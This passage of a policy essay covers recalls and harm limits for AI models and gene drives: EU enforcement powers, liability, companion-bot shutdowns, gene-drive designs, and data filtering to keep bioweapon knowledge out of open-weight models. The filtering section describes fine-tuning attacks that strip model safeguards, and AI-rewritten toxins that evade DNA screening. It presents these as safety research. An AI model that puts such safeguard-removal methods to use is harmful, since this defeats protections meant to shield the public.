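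General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under the European Commission instead. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before demanding that a developer reduce a risk to the whole Union, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. It can also open a structured dialogue first and accept binding commitments from the developer instead of issuing an order. A developer that ignores the Commission's demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

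This is close to the process Anthropic wanted in June, with evidence and a chance to reply. Its weakness is that an evaluation and a dialogue could take months, which is acceptable for a model that slowly misleads its users but not for one that is helping someone attack a power grid. A sensible law would combine the two approaches by allowing an immediate stop that expires after, say, two weeks unless the authority shows its evidence to an independent judge. But no legal power can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

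### Paying for harm afterwards

The EU has also rewritten its rules on compensation for defective products. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and count software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of personal data such as family photographs. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

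A manufacturer that still controls a product after sale remains responsible for faults that arise later, including those caused by its failure to provide a safety update. A supplier that could have repaired or switched off a dangerous hosted model will therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that the model was safe on the day of release. People normally have ten years to claim, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. Even 25 years would have been barely enough for some daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol.

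A court may also treat a recall as evidence that the product was defective. This is reasonable, but it gives firms a reason to hesitate before recalling a product voluntarily. Their incentive to recall should usually be stronger, because each further injury brings another claim. Legislators could strengthen that incentive by reducing penalties for firms that recall early.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth €1 billion can lose at most €1 billion, even if its product does €100 billion of damage, so liability gives it reason to take precautions against only 1% of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer were willing to cover the rest.

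### Recalling a companion

A proposal from the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, would apply recalls to companion bots, chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. These bots are unusual because emotional attachment, the feature that attracts users, may also harm them. A regulator would have to decide how much dependence is a defect. It would also need evidence from comparisons between users, because people who are already lonely are more likely to choose such a product.

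A recall would be technically simple, since most of these bots run on their suppliers' computers. The difficulty is the effect on users. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, removed its erotic conversations. Many users described the change as losing a partner, and some moderators posted details of suicide helplines. The next month the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

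In November 2025 another company, Character.AI, barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks before ending access. This gave teenagers and their parents some warning, but left the teenagers exposed to any harm for longer. A gradual stop is probably right for a product whose main danger is dependence. But if a bot is encouraging users to kill themselves, the supplier should switch it off the same day and have people ready to talk to those who relied on it.

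## Limiting harm when recall is impossible

A supplier can switch off a companion bot, but nobody can collect a poliovirus that is already circulating or delete a model from thousands of strangers' computers. Developers can reduce the harm before release by designing the product to spread less or do less damage. Others can protect whatever it might harm, for example by vaccinating people or fixing software.

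Built-in limits have to be ready before release, because nobody can add them to copies already out of reach. Outside defences can improve after release, and they work even against products whose makers took no precautions. Scientists have thought hardest about built-in limits for gene drives, although nobody has yet tried a gene drive in the wild.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass one on to each offspring. If a scientist alters one copy, about half the offspring inherit the change. A gene drive raises that share to nearly 100%.

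1. Scientists insert the drive at a chosen place on a chromosome. The drive includes a gene for a cutting enzyme and a guide that leads the enzyme to the matching place on the other copy.
2. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the unaltered copy.
3. The cell repairs the cut using the altered chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive into the gap.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly every egg or sperm carries it too, and the process repeats in the next generation.

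In a population of steady size, two parents leave two surviving offspring on average. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to an average of one of them, so the gene's reproduction number is 1. If a parent passes a gene drive to 95% of its offspring, the number is 2 × 0.95, or 1.9. Suppose the drive starts on one chromosome in 10,000 and does not harm its carriers. In the simplest model, it is on more than half of the chromosomes after 14 generations and more than 90% after 16. Malaria mosquitoes can produce about a dozen generations a year, though distance and dry seasons would slow the spread.

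A gene drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. With a reproduction number of 1.9, it keeps spreading unless carriers leave at least 47% fewer offspring than ordinary mosquitoes. A recall would therefore have to remove at least 47% of carriers before they bred, in every generation. Insecticide would not do this, since it kills carriers and ordinary mosquitoes alike.

NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes a gene drive from Target Malaria, a research consortium, that disrupts a gene called doublesex. Females that inherit the drive from both parents cannot lay eggs. Males and most females with a single copy can still breed, so the drive spreads until too few fertile females are left. The main obstacle is resistance. Cells sometimes repair the drive's cut by joining the loose ends, which can change the sequence so that the drive's enzyme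 no longer recognises it. The researchers chose doublesex partly because most such changes also ruin the gene, leaving the resistant insects no better off.

### Drives that should fade or stay local

Kevin Esvelt of MIT and his colleagues proposed the daisy-chain drive, which divides a gene drive's machinery into links at separate places in the genome. In a chain of three, link C makes B spread, B makes A spread, and A carries the useful change. Nothing makes C spread, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. If carrying C also reduces an insect's surviving offspring by 10%, the number of insects with C falls to 35% of its starting level after 10 generations and 12% after 20. B then declines because fewer insects have the C link that makes it spread, and A declines after B.

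DNA occasionally moves around the genome. If a link picked up the guide for copying itself, the chain could become a self-sustaining drive. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the links very different sequences, but a rearrangement that happens in one insect in a billion will probably happen somewhere if a billion insects carry the chain.

A threshold-dependent gene drive spreads only where it is already common. In one design, offspring with one modified and one ordinary parent survive half as often as other offspring, which puts the threshold at 50%. If 60% of the insects are modified and all mate at random, the offspring of modified insects survive at a relative rate of 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the offspring of ordinary ones, so the modified type takes over. In a neighbouring valley where modified migrants make up only 5% of the insects, the rates are 0.525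 and 0.975, and the modified type dies out.

This protection requires a large release. For modified insects to make up 60% of a population that starts with 10,000 wild ones, the operator has to release 15,000, whereas a self-sustaining drive might need only a handful. But the operator could later release enough ordinary insects to push the modified share back below half, which is the closest any of these designs comes to a recall.

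### Why a reversal drive does not restore the past

A reversal drive is a second gene drive that cuts the first one and copies itself into its place. It may stop the damage, but the population still carries engineered DNA. It also cannot bring back insects that have died, or anything that depended on them. If the first drive has wiped out a species on an island, no animals of that species are left there to carry the second.

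A reversal drive may also take a long time to stop the first drive. Some models predict that the two drives and ordinary insects would persist together, with the share of each rising and falling over many generations. A reversal drive can't be recalled after release either, and people would have to approve it in a hurry. A developer who counts on one should breed and test it before releasing the first drive.

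| Design | What should limit it | Main weakness | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining drive | Only resistance or natural barriers | Can cross borders from a small release | Large indoor cages |
| Daisy-chain drive | Loss of the link that nothing copies | A rearrangement could make it self-sustaining | Models, and two-link versions in caged insects |
| Threshold-dependent drive | Carriers do badly where they are rare | Needs large releases | Caged fruit flies |
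| Reversal drive | Nothing, if it is self-sustaining too | Leaves engineered DNA and ecological damage | Models and caged insects |

### Models, cages and the field

According to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*, scientists usually start testing in small cages and then move to larger indoor ones that imitate natural conditions, while using mathematical models to predict the spread outside. In large cages, Target Malaria's doublesex drive suppressed mosquito populations within a year. In December 2025 the programme published results for a second version that also makes most offspring male. This version eliminated caged populations without producing resistance.

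Those results are good evidence that the drives work on the mosquitoes tested, but weak evidence about resistance in the wild, because a cage holds far fewer insects, with much less genetic variety, than a region of Africa. Cages also contain no bats or fish, so the results don't show whether losing the mosquitoes would harm animals that eat them. Target Malaria's Federica Bernardini told NewsGhana that environmental studies suggest the target species are not essential to food chains, and that other species may fill similar roles.

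Field trials of other modified mosquitoes provide only limited evidence about gene drives. Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended* describes a test in Florida by the company Oxitec, whose mosquitoes had no gene drive. Researchers collected more than 22,000 eggs, and every one that hatched was male. The gene that killed female eggs lasted only about three generations. The trial showed that modified males can find wild mates, but it could not show how a gene designed to persist would spread, and it did not measure disease.

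Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito by late 2026, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, and Target Malaria hoped to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. The trials will not be in Burkina Faso, whose government suspended the project in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety and scientific sovereignty among its reasons. Elsewhere, Uganda has approved the import of a mosquito line that produces mostly males but has no gene drive. In June 2026, a Tanzanian team presented a gene drive intended to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026).

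International rules on gene drives are still loose. In 2018 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers a release, according to IP-Watch (2018). In 2024 they adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) welcomed the guidance as a turning point.

Conservationists are almost evenly divided over whether to pause the release of modified organisms. At the International Union for Conservation of Nature's congress in October 2025, members rejected a pause by a single vote, then approved case-by-case decisions with an 88% majority, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. More than 100 scientists and policy experts replied that no robust framework could guarantee against ecological harm.

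The biodiversity talks in August 2026 stalled over whether to set up another expert group on synthetic biology. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), writing in *CBD* for a campaigning network that wants stricter assessment, report that Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania supported the group, while Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that some countries preferred to spend the money on carrying out existing plans. The draft decision, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), still listed "adopts" and "takes note" as alternatives for its first verb. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on modified organisms in October.

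Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 preventable deaths. But the best-tested malaria drives are self-sustaining, so a trial in one village could spread across a continent. Learning from a local drive first would be safer, although covering Africa with local drives would take many large releases.

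### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

The developer of an open-weight model has a similar problem, because any limit has to keep working even when users try to remove it. Filters outside the model are useless for this, since users can simply not run them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only a little better, because the knowledge remains in the weights and a short period of further training (fine-tuning) can make it accessible again. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 public models that people had altered to remove their safeguards.

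In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the knowledge before training. (This is a different O'Brien from the one who wrote about shutting down hosted models.) They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They used all the data for some models and left out documents related to biological threats for others.

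The filter first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version treated the main set the same way, but in the final stage of training it used a small language model to judge what the flagged documents were about. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

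The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but no worse on unrelated subjects.

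The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still had little of the dangerous knowledge after all 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also undid circuit breaking, a leading rival method, but had no effect on the filtered models. This matters because many companies fine-tune models for innocent reasons.

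The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this did not help and often made the filtered models score higher.

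How much this failure matters depends on what the model offers beyond a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper to give a model can also read it. But human experts search better than beginners, and an expert model might also know what to look for and notice what is wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no direct test of this in large models when they reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

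### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems. No safeguard yet both resists tampering and stops a model from using dangerous information it retrieves. Filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies such as rudeness or for some narrow scientific topics. It may not suit computer security, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Another group found one kind of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, so the details probably matter. Nobody knows whether a much larger model could infer the removed facts from harmless ones.

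Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may not be much of a barrier. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. A useful measure would compare the cost of restoring the ability with the cost of getting it some other way, including collecting the training data.

Developers of open models publish little about their safeguards. For six of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, the documents mentioned filtering or choosing data for safety. Only the GPT-OSS documents reported tests of deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training models to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but a buyer can't tell from these documents.

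The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats data filtering and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important precautions. It also suggests that a developer who discovers a danger after release should stop downloads and offer a safer, better model, so that people abandon the old one. This should work on ordinary users, who want the best model, but it will not work on someone who kept the old one because it was dangerous.

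### Protecting people from outside

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. A month later an anonymous group published the US National Security Agency's tool for exploiting it. Nobody could recall the tool, but anyone who had installed the fix was safe from it. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that did not have the fix, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

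One defence against biological threats is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. Controlling the materials matters because instructions are useless without them. But much of the screening is voluntary, and a person with bad intentions will look for a supplier that skips it. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT obtained disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers.

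AI can also weaken the screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that protein-design software could rewrite known toxins so that screening programs missed many of the new versions. The team helped the programs' makers prepare a fix before publishing the result. With the fix, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain toxic.

Surveillance can find an organism before it hurts anyone. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found vaccine-derived poliovirus in London's sewage, and health authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Nobody in Britain is known to have been paralysed. A similar warning in Maiduguri in 2016 was less useful because the virus had already spread widely among children with little protection.

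Simple measures such as cleaner air and masks can slow a new disease until a vaccine is ready. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and an international programme now aims for 100 days. Suppose a new disease causes 1,000 cases a week, and each case leads to an average of 1.5 new cases a week later. After 100 days there would be about 330,000 new cases a week. If cleaner air and masks cut that average to 1.1, there would be about 3,900. These measures also work against an unidentified germ, whereas a vaccine has to match the germ it targets.

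### The time available to prepare

A dangerous AI ability usually appears first in a closed model and later in an open one. Defenders can use the interval to prepare if they know about the ability and can use it themselves. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. Casper and colleagues cited a gap of six to twelve months, from older studies.

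Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on its first day, and the software's maker takes 90 days to write a fix, the deadline that many security researchers allow. With a lag of four months, or about 120 days, users have 30 days to install it. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organisations that fully fixed flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks took a median of 32 days. A four-month lag is therefore slightly too short even for a typical organisation that fully fixes such flaws, while a seven-month lag would give it about 120 days.

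A longer lag would not help everyone. According to the same report, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws during the year. Many of the rest were probably in old equipment or on unmaintained networks. Automatic updates and money to replace old machines would protect these organisations better than a few more months of warning.

The lag is also an average, and it would fall to zero if somebody stole the weights of a closed model. Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by the institute's estimate an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between August and November. Defenders should treat August as the deadline. The partners cannot fix every flaw by then, so they should start with those that would do the most damage.

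Four months is far too short to prepare many of the defences against biological threats. The target for developing a vaccine is 100 days, which would leave almost no time to manufacture and distribute it, and improving the ventilation of a country's schools takes years. Governments therefore have to start these defences based on a forecast, before any model has the ability. They may waste some of the money, but cleaner air and better disease surveillance also help against natural epidemics.

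### Who pays when prevention fails

Liability cannot make a firm pay more than it owns, but insurance can raise that limit if the insurer can spread the risk. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing €10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 20. If one flaw hits every company at once, the insurer will have no claims in most years, but 1,000 claims totaling €10 billion in the year the flaw strikes. A product that spreads by copying tends to cause simultaneous losses like these, so insurers dislike covering it.

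The NotPetya attack of June 2017 used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. The American drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because governments had blamed the attack on Russia and the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, almost six years after the attack, and the remaining insurers settled the next year. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

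Where private insurance is too small to cover an accident, an industry can share the cost. Each American nuclear power site must carry $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Leading AI developers could form a similar pool. But a severe pandemic could plausibly cost $10 trillion, and $16 billion is only 0.16% of that, so governments would pay for most of a catastrophe on that scale.

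A compensation fund can pay victims without requiring them to prove fault. Since 1988 an American fund has paid people injured by vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. One reason a similar fund would suit open-weight models is that victims may never discover which model an attacker used. A tax on each copy would be impossible to collect, but a government could tax the largest training runs, which are few and expensive. The vaccine fund works because serious injuries are rare and doctors can often recognise them, and neither may be true of harm from AI.

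Gene drives can also spread across borders. If one country approves a release and the insects fly into another, the second country carries a risk it never accepted. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants countries to settle liability, monitoring and ways of stopping a release when they decide whether to approve one. A treaty supplement in force since 2018 requires its member governments to make whoever is responsible for a modified organism respond to any damage it does to biodiversity, but lets each government decide whether that operator must secure the money in advance. Money can compensate for lost crops or pay to restore a wetland, but it cannot bring back an extinct species.

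### Whether planning for failure excuses careless release

All this preparation could make developers less careful. A company that can point to a compensation fund and a stock of vaccines may find it easier to approve a release it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, for an expected harm of 50. Outside defences that halve the damage cut this to 25. But if those defences lead the company to accept a 12% chance, the expected harm rises to 60, which is more than the 50 expected with no defences and the original level of care.

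In the 1970s, the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars, claiming that drivers responded to safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later research on seat-belt laws found little sign of this. That is only partly reassuring, because reckless drivers endanger themselves, while most of the harm from a released model or organism falls on people other than its developers. Developers therefore have more reason than drivers to take extra risks when safeguards are added.

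Still, refusing to prepare outside defences would leave the public exposed to thieves, foreign states and the least careful developer in the world, none of whom will wait for a responsible company's decision. It makes more sense to prepare them without weakening the release gate. Assessors should count only defences that already work, such as fixes that hospitals have installed, not promised ones. Developers should also pay towards the defences their products make necessary, so that a riskier release costs them more.

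Planning for failure can also give a developer a reason to hold a product back. If hospitals need nine months to install a fix and open models are four months behind, publishing the weights now would leave those hospitals exposed.
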